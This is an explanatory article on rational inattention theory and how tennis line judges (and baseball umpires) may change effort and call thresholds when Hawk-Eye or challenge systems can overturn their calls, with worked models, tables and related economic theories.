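# Rational inattention and how officials respond to automated correction

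## Officials whose calls a machine can reverse

In automated correction, or automated review, a person decides first and a system then checks the decision and can reverse it. Professional tennis adopted this arrangement in 2006. Officials still called balls in or out, but a player who disagreed could ask for a review by Hawk-Eye, a system of cameras and computers that reconstructs where the ball landed. Major League Baseball followed in 2026 with a challenge system for balls and strikes. Economists study these systems because officials may make different calls when they know a machine can overturn them. One theory for predicting the difference is rational inattention, which holds that attention takes effort and that people put only as much effort into a decision as it is worth to them.

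### From the call to the screen

In the first-set tie-break of the 2007 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer was serving to Rafael Nadal at 6–5. Nadal hit a backhand down the line and the officials called it out, which would have given Federer the set. Nadal challenged, and according to the Reuters report in the NZ Herald, Hawk-Eye showed that the ball had clipped the line. Yandell recounts in *Why Roger Won* that the players replayed the point and Federer missed a forehand, which made the score 6–6.

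Line judges call the lines assigned to them. Under the International Tennis Federation's *Rules of Tennis* (2026), the chair umpire, who runs the match, may overrule a line judge only immediately, only when sure of a clear mistake, and never because a player has complained. The initial call is the line judge's call or, if there was an overrule, the chair umpire's. A player who wants a review must either ask for it on the shot that ended the point or stop playing during the rally. The chair umpire can refuse a request that comes late or seems unreasonable.

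If the request is proper, the chair umpire tells the stadium who is challenging, on which line, and whether the call was in or out. Tennis New Zealand's *Review Official* sets out the duties of the review official, who sits in a booth and identifies the bounce in question. The ball's computed path and landing spot then appear on a large screen, so players, officials and spectators see the result at the same time. The call changes if the image contradicts it; if the image agrees, the call stands and the player loses one challenge. The call also stands if the system cannot produce an answer, and nobody can appeal the outcome.

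Today's rules allow each player three unsuccessful challenges a set and one more in a tie-break, with no limit on successful ones. In the first years, players had two or three a set. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, the leading study of how tennis officials responded to Hawk-Eye, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) report that players very rarely ran out of challenges. Players could therefore contest nearly every call an official made.

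### Correction, advice and automation

Correction differs from other uses of a machine in the order of events. Line judges make the call without seeing Hawk-Eye's assessment. With advice, the person sees a recommendation or a risk score before deciding, and researchers mostly want to know how far the person trusts it. The examples of advice that Almog and colleagues survey come from outside sport, including hiring, radiology and child protection. Under correction, the official has no recommendation to trust, so any change in how they make the initial call comes from expecting a later check.

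Full automation removes the initial human call, and tennis has mostly adopted it. Infobae's *Roland Garros y la última resistencia del tenis* (2026) reports that most events on the men's tour now use live electronic calling, in which the system makes every line call. Wimbledon allowed challenges from 2007 to 2024, according to the Associated Press (2025), and dropped them in 2025 when it replaced its roughly 300 line judges. About 80 of them stayed on as court assistants, but Feng Li (2025), of Bayes Business School in London, notes that they had no part in the calls and that players could not formally challenge the system's calls.

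The French Open is the only Grand Slam tournament that still uses line judges. Its courts are clay, so the ball leaves a mark that the chair umpire can climb down and inspect. This lets a person correct the line judge's call, but the correction can also be wrong. In a 2026 match between Casper Ruud and João Fonseca, the chair umpire inspected a mark and ruled Fonseca's shot in, while electronic line-calling on television showed it out. Hindustan Times' *French Open boss rejects electronic line-calling despite Casper Ruud controversy* quotes the tournament's director as supporting the use of human officials for 2026 and leaving 2027 open.

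Top-level tennis has largely stopped using automated correction, although the rules still include the challenge procedure for tournaments that want it. Baseball adopted automated correction just as tennis was abandoning it. Umpires still make the first call on balls and strikes, and players can challenge it.

### Two mistakes and their remedies

A line call can go wrong in two directions. A *mistaken in call* treats as in a ball that landed out. A *mistaken out call* treats as out a ball that landed in. (Earlier versions of the tennis study used the labels Type I and Type II.)

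In calls and out calls affect a tennis match differently. The ITF's *Duties and Procedures for Officials* (2025) provides no spoken call for a good ball, only a discreet signal with the palms down, and the rally continues. When an official shouts "out", play stops. The remedy after a successful challenge therefore depends on which call was wrong.

| Initial call | Review shows | Circumstances | What happens next |
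|---|---|---|---|
| In | Out | Rally or second serve | The point is over and the challenger wins it |
| In | Out | First serve | The serve becomes a fault and the server hits a second serve |
| Out | In | The opponent might have reached the ball | The players replay the point |
| Out | In | A clear ace or winner | The player who hit the ball wins the point |

The chair umpire chooses between the last two rows. Under the ITF procedures, the umpire must order a replay unless the opponent could not possibly have retrieved the ball, and the opponent gets the benefit of any reasonable doubt. The Swedish Tennis Association's *Procedures ELC Lite systems* (2023) describes the same test as whether the opponent had "a play" on the ball.

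Hawk-Eye could establish where Nadal's backhand landed, but whether Federer would have returned it was a matter of opinion. An umpire has to give such an opinion in front of two players who have just watched the screen contradict the officials, and either of them may dispute it. Replaying the point does not restore the interrupted rally either because, as Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) points out, nobody can put the ball back into motion and resume where play left off. Federer might have hit the next ball for a winner and taken the set, or Nadal's shot might have won the point outright. Instead, they played a new point from the serve.

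The same final included a mistaken "in" call, and correcting it required no such ruling. In the second set, Federer was serving at 15–30 and hit a first serve that nobody called out. Nadal challenged, the screen showed the ball wide, and Federer hit a second serve.

Some mistaken in calls may never reach review. A player who thinks the opponent's ball landed out during a rally must stop playing to challenge the call, and loses the point if the ball was in. A player in a strong position may well prefer to play on. The *correction rate*, the share of initial mistakes of a given kind that review reverses, therefore depends on which calls players challenge as well as on the cameras, and it may differ between mistaken in calls and mistaken out calls.

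### How officials might respond

Officials might put in less effort if they expect review to correct their mistakes. This is the *safety-net effect*. Watching a line closely for hours takes effort, and getting a call right the first time matters less when review can reverse it. But the argument is limited because review reverses only the mistakes that players challenge, and replaying a point doesn't fully undo a wrong call.

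The opposite expectation is that officials will look harder to avoid being overruled in public. Television commentators could already use Hawk-Eye replays to criticise a call before 2006, but the challenge system added a reversal during the match itself, with the evidence shown to everyone in the stadium. Embarrassment may be enough to motivate officials, without much concern for promotion. Almog and colleagues report that for the first couple of years, Hawk-Eye's measurements played no part in how tennis graded its umpires.

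Both of these claims are about effort, but officials can look as hard as before and still call differently, by changing which mistake they risk. Suppose a line judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a ball was out. If the two mistakes are equally unpleasant, the judge should call it out. Now suppose a mistaken out call becomes twice as unpleasant as a mistaken in call, because it brings a stopped rally and a quarrel over the replay on top of the public reversal. Doubling the 40 per cent risk of a mistaken out call gives 80, which is more than the 60 for a mistaken in call, so the judge should call the ball in. The judge should call it out only if the chance that it was out is above two in three.

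That required degree of certainty is the official's *threshold*. An official who raises the threshold for an out call makes fewer mistaken out calls and more mistaken in calls, even with the same eyesight and concentration. In a sport where reversing an in call caused more trouble than reversing an out call, officials would have a reason to lower that threshold instead. An official can also combine responses, for example by looking harder while becoming more reluctant to call out, so it is hard to tell from the number of mistakes alone how an official responded.

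The calls that stand after review are an even poorer measure of how well officials judge. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials without review get 12 of every 100 close calls wrong, and all 12 stand. Under review they relax and get 15 wrong, of which review reverses five, leaving ten. *Final accuracy*, the share of calls that are right after review, has risen from 88% to 90%, while *initial accuracy*, the share that were right when the official made them, has fallen from 88% to 85%. A tournament director may care mainly about final accuracy, but only initial accuracy measures how the officials' own performance has changed. Daniel Martin, who co-wrote the tennis study, made the same distinction to Kellogg Insight, explaining that the research concerned how good umpires are and that the quality of final decisions was a separate matter.

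### Why sport suits the question

In many other settings it is hard to tell whether a decision was a mistake. To say that a judge was wrong to release or detain a defendant before trial, a researcher must first decide how much risk justifies detention. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court, which is known as the problem of selective labels. The judge may also know something that an algorithm does not, so the judge is not necessarily wrong when the two disagree. Almog and colleagues give these difficulties as reasons for studying tennis.

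A line call in tennis has two possible answers, and the official has little private knowledge that could justify disagreeing with the cameras. The Hawk-Eye camera system records where balls land whether or not anyone challenges, so researchers can find mistakes that nobody caught. At some tournaments it was recording before players had the right to challenge, so researchers can also study officials working without review. But the location data do not include the officials' calls, so the researchers had to reconstruct them from challenge records and from how each point continued, and they used video to check the method.

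Hawk-Eye's makers put the benchmark's average error at 3.6 mm, for a ball 67 mm across. In the fourth set of the 2007 final, Nadal hit a forehand that the officials called out and the screen showed in, by a millimetre or less by Yandell's account. The chair umpire told Federer that he had also seen it out. In *You cannot be serious!* (2008), Harry Collins and Robert Evans warned that viewers easily mistake such reconstructions for what happened, and they suggested ways to measure and show the uncertainty in the system's readings. Almog and colleagues treat the reading as the truth, as the men's tour does, which probably misclassifies some calls in both directions among the very closest balls. Their approach is easier to defend as a description of what officials face, because the reading decides the challenge even when it is wrong.

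## How rational inattention explains mistakes

Before tennis players could challenge calls, officials at top men's events got about 0.6% of all bounces wrong, but most bounces are nowhere near a line. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the tennis study, reports an error rate of 13.9% for balls within 100 mm of the line and 32.9% for balls within 20 mm. According to rational inattention, officials could have been right more often, but only with more effort than the extra accuracy was worth to them. Another possible explanation is that human eyesight cannot do much better. The difference matters for automated correction because review can change what a right call is worth to an official but cannot improve eyesight.

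### From slow prices to single choices

The theory comes from macroeconomics. Prices and spending respond slowly to news, and economists used to explain the delay with separate frictions, such as the cost of changing a price list. Christopher Sims, an economist at Princeton, thought one cause might be enough: people come across far more useful information than they can attend to. In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), he modelled a person as a communication channel with limited capacity, like an internet connection that carries only so many bits per second.

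Economists had already assumed that people see the world with some error, and Sims added that people choose that error. Someone with limited attention decides which facts to know precisely and which to know roughly, so the pattern of their mistakes depends on what they stand to gain or lose. In *Rational inattention* (2005), Sims criticised other economists for assuming a convenient bell-shaped error instead of working out which errors people would choose.

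Sims's examples involved continuous quantities, such as how much to spend this year. A line call is a choice between two options, and the theory for such choices came later, about a decade ago according to a short history of the field by Engh (2026). In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2015) proved the central result, that a rationally inattentive person chooses partly at random, with probabilities that follow a version of the logit formula. Economists had long used that formula to describe choices such as bus or train, without a good explanation for the randomness. Michael Woodford had also noticed the connection in an early note, *Random Discrete Adjustment* (online since 2017).

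Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, solved the same problem by starting from what a person believes when choosing. Their version suits line calls well because a researcher with camera data can count how often balls called in really were in. In 2015 they worked out which patterns of choice are consistent with some cost of attention, whatever its form. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) explain the conditions in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*. People must pick the best action given what they have learned, and they must not be able to gain overall by swapping their attention between decisions.

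### Putting a price on looking

To say that attention has a price, the theory needs a unit of attention. It borrows one from the engineering of communication. *Entropy* measures how uncertain someone is. It is zero when they are sure and highest when the possibilities are equally likely. If an official thinks the ball is in with probability r, the entropy is

H(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

At even odds this comes to 0.693, and for an official who is 90% sure it is 0.325.

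*Mutual information* is the amount by which looking reduces entropy on average. Let m be the probability that the ball is in before the official looks (the *prior*). After looking, the official calls the ball in with probability f, and then believes it is in with probability q. Otherwise the official calls it out, and believes it is in with the lower probability p. These beliefs after looking are the *posteriors*. The information taken in is the starting entropy minus the average entropy that remains:

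I = H(m) − [f H(q) + (1 − f) H(p)]

Matějka and McKay explain this quantity using yes-or-no questions. Suppose a person learns by asking such questions, and each takes the same effort. If the person chooses the questions well, the expected number of questions is proportional to I.

The official's problem is then to maximise

expected payoff − κ × I

where κ, the attention cost, is the payoff that a person gives up for each unit of information, as *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) defines it. Nothing in the problem restricts how the official looks. They may watch equally hard for both kinds of ball, or look in a way that rarely misses a ball that is out but sometimes raises a false alarm.

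Each call has only one posterior because an official who distinguished "probably in" from "almost certainly in", but called the ball in either way, would have spent attention on a distinction that didn't affect the call.

### Two states and two calls

Caplin and Dean solve the problem graphically. The horizontal axis shows the probability that the ball is in, from 0 to 1. For each call, they plot the expected payoff at each probability plus κ times the entropy there, because uncertainty that the official leaves unresolved takes no attention. The payoff alone would be a straight line, but the entropy bends it into a hump. A straight line resting on top of both humps touches the one for "out" at p and the one for "in" at q. These are the posteriors at which the official should stop and make the call.

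The formulas come from following the ruler to the edges of the picture. At the right-hand edge the ball is certainly in. A line that touches a hump at posterior r reaches that edge at a height equal to the payoff from making that call on a ball that is in, minus κ ln r. The ruler touches both humps, so this height must be the same for both calls. The difference between the two payoffs is the official's *stake* when the ball is in: how much better off they are with the right call than with the wrong one. Therefore

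stake when in = κ ln(q / p)

and, by the same reasoning at the left-hand edge,

stake when out = κ ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Write a for the stake when in divided by κ, and b for the stake when out divided by κ. The two equations become q = e^a p and 1 − p = e^b (1 − q), and solving them gives

p = (e^b − 1) / (e^(a+b) − 1)  and  q = e^a p

The prior m does not appear in either posterior. It only determines how often the official makes each call. The posteriors, weighted by how often each call is made, must average to m, so the share of balls called in is f = (m − p) / (q − p). This works only if m lies between p and q. If m is above q, the official calls the ball in without looking, and if m is below p, the official calls it out without looking.

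If a right call is worth 1 and a wrong call 0, both stakes are 1. If the odds are also even, accuracy is 1 / (1 + e^(−1/κ)). Even odds are close to those in tennis, where, before review, 45% of the balls within 100 mm of the line were out.

| Attention cost κ | Accuracy | Information taken in | Cost of attention | Payoff after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.603 | 0.151 | 0.831 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.328 | 0.164 | 0.717 |
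| 1 | 73% | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.562 |

Guessing would yield 0.5, so looking is worthwhile in every row, though only barely at κ = 2. Accuracy depends only on the ratio of stake to cost, so halving both stakes has the same effect on an official's calls as doubling κ. The official at κ = 0.5 has a higher total attention cost than the one at κ = 0.25, but learns much less.

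An official with κ = 0.5 may already be 90% sure that the ball is in, perhaps because it seemed to be dropping well inside the line. The posteriors at this cost are 12% and 88%. Since 90% lies outside that range, the official should call the ball in without looking. Finding out for certain would raise the expected payoff by 0.1, from 0.9 to 1, but would cost 0.5 × 0.325, or about 0.16. A more casual look would also cost more than it is worth. If it led the official to call 6% of such balls out and be right about 88% of those, while the in calls became 95% reliable, the gain would be about 0.046 and the cost about 0.058.

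With a milder prior, the official still looks but makes different mistakes. An official who is 70% sure before looking that the ball is in still gets 88% of calls right, but miscalls only 4% of the balls that are in and 30% of the balls that are out, compared with 12% of each at even odds. Only the official's expectation differs between the two cases, though an onlooker might attribute the change to bias or a fear of stopping play.

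Raising the stake on one kind of mistake increases the official's effort and also moves the threshold for each call. With even odds and κ = 0.5 again, suppose the stake doubles when the ball is in, so that a mistaken "out" call is twice as bad as a mistaken "in" call. The official now calls a ball out only when 98% sure. They wrongly call "out" on just over 1% of the balls that are in, and "in" on about 15% of the balls that are out. They also take in about a third more information than with equal stakes. In this model, the changes in effort and threshold come from a single calculation.

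### Mistakes worth making

The official at κ = 0.5 gets about one close call in eight wrong and, by their own standards, should not try to do better. The attention needed for complete certainty would subtract 0.347 from the payoff and leave 0.653, which is less than the 0.717 that comes from being right 88% of the time. The mistakes are optimal in the sense that the official could have avoided any one of them, but always looking hard enough to avoid them all would take more attention than the added accuracy is worth.

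Caplin and Dean define a mistake from the point of view of a fully informed observer, who can see that the other action would have had a better outcome. Almog and colleagues also count a call as a mistake if it differs from the objectively right answer. They concede in a footnote that one could fairly say umpires make no mistakes, because wrong calls follow from the effort it takes to be informed. The observer's definition is more useful for studying review, since researchers can apply it using the cameras, without knowing anything about the official's effort.

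The payoff in the model includes only what the official cares about. If a wrong call loses a player the set, that harm may barely count in the payoff. An error rate can therefore be optimal for the official but much too high for everyone else, which gives tournaments a reason to change the official's stakes.

Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in their review *Rational Inattention*, regard the model as a description of how people behave once they have had time to learn what is worth looking at. It does not require officials to solve equations during a rally. They expect the model to work best for repeated decisions and less well for sudden, unfamiliar ones, such as how to react when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins. Line judging is repetitive, which favours the model, but each bounce is over almost at once, so the official has to decide most of the strategy (where to look,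 how closely to concentrate) before the ball arrives.

Rational inattention has a further justification for slower judgements, where a person may gather evidence bit by bit until they are sure enough to act. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) cites work by Hébert and Woodford, and by Morris and Strack, showing that such a person can make the same choices as one who picked their posterior beliefs in advance, provided the costs take a suitable form.

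Beliefs can also be wrong from the start. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that the mathematics works just as well with a mistaken prior, but the damage is greater because people also use the prior to decide where to direct their attention. An official who is wrongly 90% sure that a certain player's shots land in will not look closely enough to discover the error, and will not realize that looking more closely would be worth the effort.

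### Balls near the line

The most serious objection to using the model for line calls is that mutual information does not account for how much harder it is to judge a ball 5 mm out than one 90 mm out. In Matějka and McKay's formula, where the ball landed affects the chance of each call only through the payoffs, which are the same for every ball that is out. The model therefore predicts that officials will miscall both balls equally often, and that the error rate on each side of the line will not vary with distance.

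Officials made more mistakes on balls closer to the line. In matches before review, they got about 9% of balls between 20 and 100 mm from the line wrong and 33% of the closer ones, based on counts from Almog and colleagues. To produce these error rates with even odds and stakes of 1, κ would have to be about 0.4 for the farther balls and 1.4 for the closer ones.

Entropy fails here because it measures information in yes-or-no questions. Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss experiments in which people judge which of two colours is more common among 100 balls on a screen. A split of 49 to 51 is far harder to see than a split of 10 to 90, but if people could ask someone knowledgeable "which colour has more?", they would need only one question in either case, and entropy would be the right measure. It would also suit a line judge who could ask Hawk-Eye, but not one who has to rely on their eyes.

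Sims's 2005 paper had already drawn a similar boundary. It limits the theory to freely available information that people fail to process, and treats bits as a poor measure of the resources needed to investigate something. Running a clinical trial and stepping outside to check for rain may each settle an even-odds question, and so yield one bit, but the trial takes far more time and money. A line call falls somewhere between processing available information and investigating. The bounce happens in plain view, but judging the last few millimetres may be more like taking a measurement than attending to what is already visible.

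Almog and colleagues deal with distance by assuming that κ is higher when the ball is harder to judge. This is workable but ad hoc. If the cost depends on how far the ball is from the line, the official must know the distance, though not the side, before deciding how hard to look. They also allow κ to differ between balls that are in and balls that are out, partly because people tend to see a moving object as further along its path than it is. When the two costs differ, the edge equations above gain an extra term, equal to the difference between the costs times the difference between the posteriors. The 2025 paper omits this term, but its two estimates of κ are close, at 0.58 and 0.51, so the omission amounts to only about 5% of the stake.

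Other economists have made the cost itself depend on nearness. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, start from the idea of taking a measurement and arrive at a cost of telling two positions apart that varies with κ / (distance between them)². By this rule, telling apart balls 5 mm either side of the line, which are 10 mm apart, is 324 times as costly as telling apart balls 90 mm either side, which are 180 mm apart. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) keeps more of Sims's approach and proposes a version of entropy with several parts, so that similar-looking states can cost more to distinguish. Hébert and Woodford have also studied measures of information that allow for how alike two states look. Economists have not settled on one of these approaches, and Maćkowiak and colleagues think different situations probably call for different costs.

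For line calls, any of them would replace the two flat stretches with an error rate that rises towards the line, as the real one does. They would also change the predicted effect of higher stakes. If looking harder works like taking a more precise measurement, it should help little with a ball that touches the edge of the line, where the call stays close to a coin toss, or with a ball 200 mm away, which officials get right anyway. Accuracy should improve mostly at distances in between. With mutual information and a single κ, it would improve equally at every distance.

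### If attention cannot be bought

In Sims's 2003 model, people have a fixed capacity for attention and can only decide how to use it. For any single decision, the formulas for p and q still hold, but κ now stands for the value to the official of an extra unit of capacity. When the stakes or the prior change, Sims's model gives different predictions from the model in which κ is fixed.

Suppose an official can take in 0.328 units of information per ball and no more. At even odds they are right 88% of the time, exactly like the official who pays κ = 0.5. Multiply both stakes by ten, and the paying official becomes almost perfect while the one with fixed capacity stays at 88%. Or suppose both are already 90% sure that the ball is in. The paying official doesn't look. The other has only 0.325 units of uncertainty left, which is within capacity, and so can remove all of it at no charge. (If they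 could save the capacity for the next ball, looking at this one would have a price again, and the contrast would be less stark.)

If officials had a fixed capacity for attention, automated correction would not produce the safety-net effect that people expect. Officials would go on judging as well as before if review lowered the stakes of both kinds of mistake in the same proportion. Review could still make one kind of mistake more unpleasant than the other, and officials would then make fewer mistakes of that kind and more of the other.

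Some cost functions fall between these extremes. Caplin and Dean found in the laboratory that higher rewards improved accuracy less than mutual information implies, and proposed a wider family of cost functions that allows for this weaker response. The best posteriors can still be found by drawing a straight line across the humps of the net payoff curve. An official who is sure enough beforehand may therefore still decide not to look, and small changes in the prior still don't change the posteriors.

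The experimental evidence is mostly against a strictly fixed capacity for attention. Caplin and colleagues reanalysed several experiments and found that people were more attentive when rewards were higher if they were counting balls or comparing shapes, but found no clear effect when people judged the size of an angle. They suggest that a fixed-capacity model may suit tasks in which extra effort does not help much. Judging a ball's bounce to within a few millimetres could well be such a task. If so, higher stakes would do little to improve the closest calls, even if they improved the others.

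## When the prospect of correction raises effort and when it lowers it

Automated correction changes the stakes for an official, because a mistake that review may reverse matters differently to them than one that will stand. It doesn't change what the official expects before looking or the attention cost κ. Whether officials try harder or less hard therefore depends on how they feel about mistakes that review corrects.

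### What a corrected mistake is worth

In the 2024 and 2025 versions of their tennis study, Almog and colleagues gave each outcome a payoff. A right call is worth 1 to the official and a mistake that stands is worth 0. A mistake that review reverses is worth 1 + c. The 1 is there because the right call prevails in the end, and c, the *overruling penalty*, is what the official loses by being caught. It is zero or negative. (The November 2026 version leaves this model out.)

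Review reverses only a share η of mistakes, so before making a call, an official has to consider the average payoff of a mistake. If η = 0.4, review reverses 40 of every 100 mistakes. Those 40 each have a payoff of 1 + c and the other 60 have a payoff of 0, so the average is 0.4 × (1 + c).

| | The ball was in | The ball was out |
|---|---|---|
| Official calls it in | 1 | η(1 + c), with the η and c of mistaken in calls |
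| Official calls it out | η(1 + c), with the η and c of mistaken out calls | 1 |

Each kind of mistake has its own correction rate and its own penalty.

At c = 0, the official values a corrected mistake as much as a correct call. Almog and colleagues interpret this as an official who wants the correct call to stand, perhaps out of concern for the players, and does not mind having been wrong in public. At c = −1, a corrected mistake is worth 0, the same as an uncorrected one, because the pleasure of seeing the right call prevail and the pain of being caught cancel out. An official who cared only about their own record of right and wrong calls would have the same payoffs. Below −1, the official would rather have the mistake stand than have it corrected.

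The penalty c covers more than embarrassment. Almog and colleagues include the arguments that follow a reversal, and c should also include regret that a correction doesn't fully undo the mistake. An official who regrets that a replayed point can't restore the interrupted rally values a corrected mistake at less than 1, even without feeling any shame. But c excludes any embarrassment that television replays already caused before 2006, which is part of the original gap between 1 and 0.

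Some of the model's simplifications matter. A correct call gives the official a utility of 1 whether or not a player challenges it. If officials enjoy being vindicated by review, they have another reason to be right, which the model leaves out. The model also assigns a single penalty to each kind of mistake, although calling a ball in is presumably more embarrassing when it landed 80 mm out than when it landed 2 mm out. Almog and colleagues note that the model is static, so an official's feelings about being overruled do not change after it happens.

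### The turning point at −1

Subtracting the average payoff of a mistake from the 1 for a right call gives the stake:

stake = 1 − η(1 + c)

Without review, η is zero and the stake is 1, so review changes the stake by −η(1 + c). If c is above −1, the stake falls. The official has less to lose from a mistake and puts in less effort, which is the safety-net effect. If c is exactly −1, the stake stays at 1 and the official makes the same calls as before. If c is below −1, the stake rises and the official puts in more effort.

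The correction rate affects the size of the response but not its direction. Giving players more challenges, or a better view of the bounce, would make a relaxed official more relaxed and an anxious official more careful. It would not affect an official at c = −1.

The table uses an attention cost of 0.5, a correction rate of 0.4 and even odds that the ball is in, with the same penalty for both mistakes.

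| Overruling penalty c | Stake | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy | Cost of attention | Official's payoff after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 88% | 88% | 0.164 | 0.717 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 77% | 86% | 0.076 | 0.785 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 83% | 90% | 0.120 | 0.745 |
| −1 | 1 | 88% | 93% | 0.164 | 0.717 |
| −2 | 1.4 | 94% | 97% | 0.237 | 0.683 |

At c = 0, review makes final decisions less accurate. Officials get 23 calls in 100 wrong and review reverses nine of them, so 14 wrong calls stand, compared with 12 without review. The officials are better off, since they use less than half as much attention and players find some of the mistakes. At c = −2, final accuracy is the highest in the table and the officials' payoff is the lowest.

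A modest penalty prevents the loss in final accuracy. With these numbers, final accuracy matches the old 88% when c is about −0.24. When c is between −0.24 and −1, officials put in less effort, but review corrects more mistakes than the reduced effort adds. So a safety-net effect on its own doesn't show that review was a bad idea.

A much higher correction rate would also solve the problem. For the official at c = 0, review has to reverse about 63% of mistakes to bring final accuracy back to 88%. Final accuracy is lowest at a correction rate of around 36%, where officials already put in much less effort and most of their mistakes still stand. At 100%, the official has no reason to look at all and guesses at random, and review corrects every mistake. This is close to full automation, though an official still makes the initial calls.

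With even odds and no penalty, a little review lowers final accuracy only for officials who would get more than about 78% of calls right on their own. Less accurate officials have less accuracy to lose by relaxing, and they make more errors for review to correct.

The safety-net effect can also be abrupt. At κ = 0.5 and with both stakes at 1, an official who is 80% sure beforehand that the ball is in still finds it worthwhile to look, and gets 88% of such calls right. If review cuts both stakes to 0.6, looking is worthwhile only for an official who starts out between 23% and 77% sure that the ball is in. The official who is 80% sure now calls the ball in without looking. Accuracy on those calls drops to 80%, and every mistake is an out ball called in.

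This analysis treats the correction rate as fixed, although players decide what to challenge. If they noticed that officials had become careless, they would probably challenge more. For officials with c above −1, the higher correction rate would lower the stake again and make them even more careless. For officials with c below −1, better calls would lead players to challenge less, which would weaken the officials' incentive to be careful. The model does not include players, so it cannot show how strong either effect would be.

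### When one mistake is much worse than the other

A heavier penalty makes officials look harder when review raises the stakes of both kinds of mistake in proportion, but it may not when the penalty falls mainly on one kind. Tennis officials had a reason to dread especially wrongly calling a ball out, because that could lead to an argument over whether to replay the point.

In this example, the ball is difficult, with κ = 2, and is equally likely to be in or out. The stake stays at 1 when the ball is out and rises when the ball is in, so a mistaken out call becomes steadily worse. For comparison, the last column shows accuracy if both stakes rise together.

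| Stake when the ball is in | Balls in, called out | Balls out, called in | Accuracy | Information taken in | Accuracy if both stakes rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% | 62% | 0.030 | 62% |
| 1.2 | 22% | 54% | 62% | 0.032 | 65% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 74% | 58% | 0.026 | 68% |
| 2 | 1% | 97% | 51% | 0.004 | 73% |
| 2.1 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 | 74% |

As the stake grows, the official's effort rises a little, then falls, reaching zero at a stake of about 2.09. At that stake and above, the official calls every ball in without looking. With a correction rate of 0.4, a stake of 1.5 corresponds to a penalty of −2.25 for mistaken out calls, and a stake of 2.09 to a penalty of about −3.7.

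An official can avoid mistaken out calls by looking harder or by no longer calling balls out. When the stakes are equal, this official calls a ball out on being 62% sure. When the stake on a mistaken out call rises to 1.5, the official must be 74% sure, which takes a lot of attention if the ball is hard to see. Calling the ball in takes hardly any. The official still loses something by calling in a ball that was out, but that loss has not grown.

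Whether the official raises or lowers effort depends on the attention cost. Suppose the penalty is so severe that the official will call a ball out only when certain. Starting from even odds, a one-in-a-hundred chance of becoming certain that the ball is out has an attention cost of about 0.01 × κ × ln 2. The chance is worth 0.01, because the stake when the ball is out is 1. At κ = 2 the attention cost is 0.014, so the official does better not to look. At κ = 0.5 it is only 0.0035, so the official keeps looking however severe the penalty is. At even odds, a penalty on mistaken out calls can end all effort only if κ is more than about 1.44 times the stake when the ball is out. The rough estimate of 1.4 for tennis balls within 20 mm of the line is just below that threshold.

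The result also depends on what the official expects beforehand. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt work out the starting beliefs at which a rationally inattentive person stops looking when the two stakes differ. Their formulas reproduce the cut-off of 2.09 and show that higher stakes widen the range of beliefs at which looking is worthwhile. Both results hold because the range shifts as it widens. At κ = 2, it runs from 38% to 62% with equal stakes, and from 18% to 50% once the stake when the ball is in reaches 2.09. An official who starts at even odds then stops looking, because 50% is now the top of the range. An official who starts 30% sure that the ball is in, and who used to call it out without looking, now has a reason to check.

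An equal penalty on both mistakes does not have this effect, provided review corrects both at the same rate. Raising both stakes in proportion is equivalent to making attention less burdensome, so the official never chooses to learn less. At κ = 2, accuracy rises from 62% to 68% when both stakes are raised to 1.5. An official with a fixed capacity for attention would also keep making an effort, because using that capacity is no burden and any information that might change the call is useful.

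In an early version of the tennis study, Almog and colleagues therefore warned that changing the relative penalties for different types of error may increase the total number of wrong calls, especially where accuracy is already hard to improve.

### Other theories of being overruled

Economists had studied the discouraging effect of a superior's veto long before Hawk-Eye. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole describe a superior and a subordinate who have to choose a project. Each can put in effort to find out which projects are good. The superior succeeds with probability E and, when informed, imposes their own choice. Only when the superior remains uninformed does the subordinate's knowledge count. If the subordinate's favourite project is worth b to them, the gain from discovering it is

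(1 − E) × b

With E at 0.4 and b at 1, this is 0.6, the same as a tennis official's stake at c = 0 when review corrects 40% of mistakes. In both cases, people put in less effort because their effort may not affect the outcome.

The theories differ on what happens when being overruled is embarrassing. Hawk-Eye reverses a call only if it was wrong, so an official who hates being overruled can avoid it by looking harder. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an informed superior imposes the project they prefer however much the subordinate has learned, so more work doesn't protect the subordinate. Adding embarrassment to the model would not restore the subordinate's initiative, and could weaken it further if only people who propose a project risk having it rejected. The results differ because the model assumes that the superior and the subordinate want different things, whereas a line call and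 its review are held to the same standard of correctness.

Aghion and Tirole also found that a superior may benefit from being too busy to check everything, because subordinates then show more initiative. The limit on tennis challenges could have a similar effect on officials with c above −1 by keeping the correction rate down. It would reduce the motivation of officials with c below −1.

Boyacı and colleagues study advice rather than correction. In their model, a case is good only if two pieces of evidence are both favourable. The machine reads the first piece perfectly, with no mental effort from the person. An unfavourable result settles the case, while a favourable one makes the person more optimistic and leaves them to decide how much attention to give the second piece.

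Suppose a person has an attention cost of 0.5, gains 1 from a right decision, and initially believes that 10% of cases are good. Without the machine, the person does best to reject every case unseen, and is right 90% of the time. With the machine, three-quarters of the cases are settled as bad, and the chance of a good case in the remaining quarter rises to 40%. Those cases are worth looking at. The person gets 88% of them right, which brings overall accuracy to 97%. But the person now spends effort where they spent none before, and wrongly accepts some bad cases (about 1% of all cases), which never happened without the machine. The general result in *Human and Machine* is that machine input always improves accuracy but can increase some errors and the effort people expend.

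Effort can also fall. If the person starts at even odds and a favourable reading raises the chance to 90%, they no longer have any reason to look. Accuracy still rises, from 88% to 94%.

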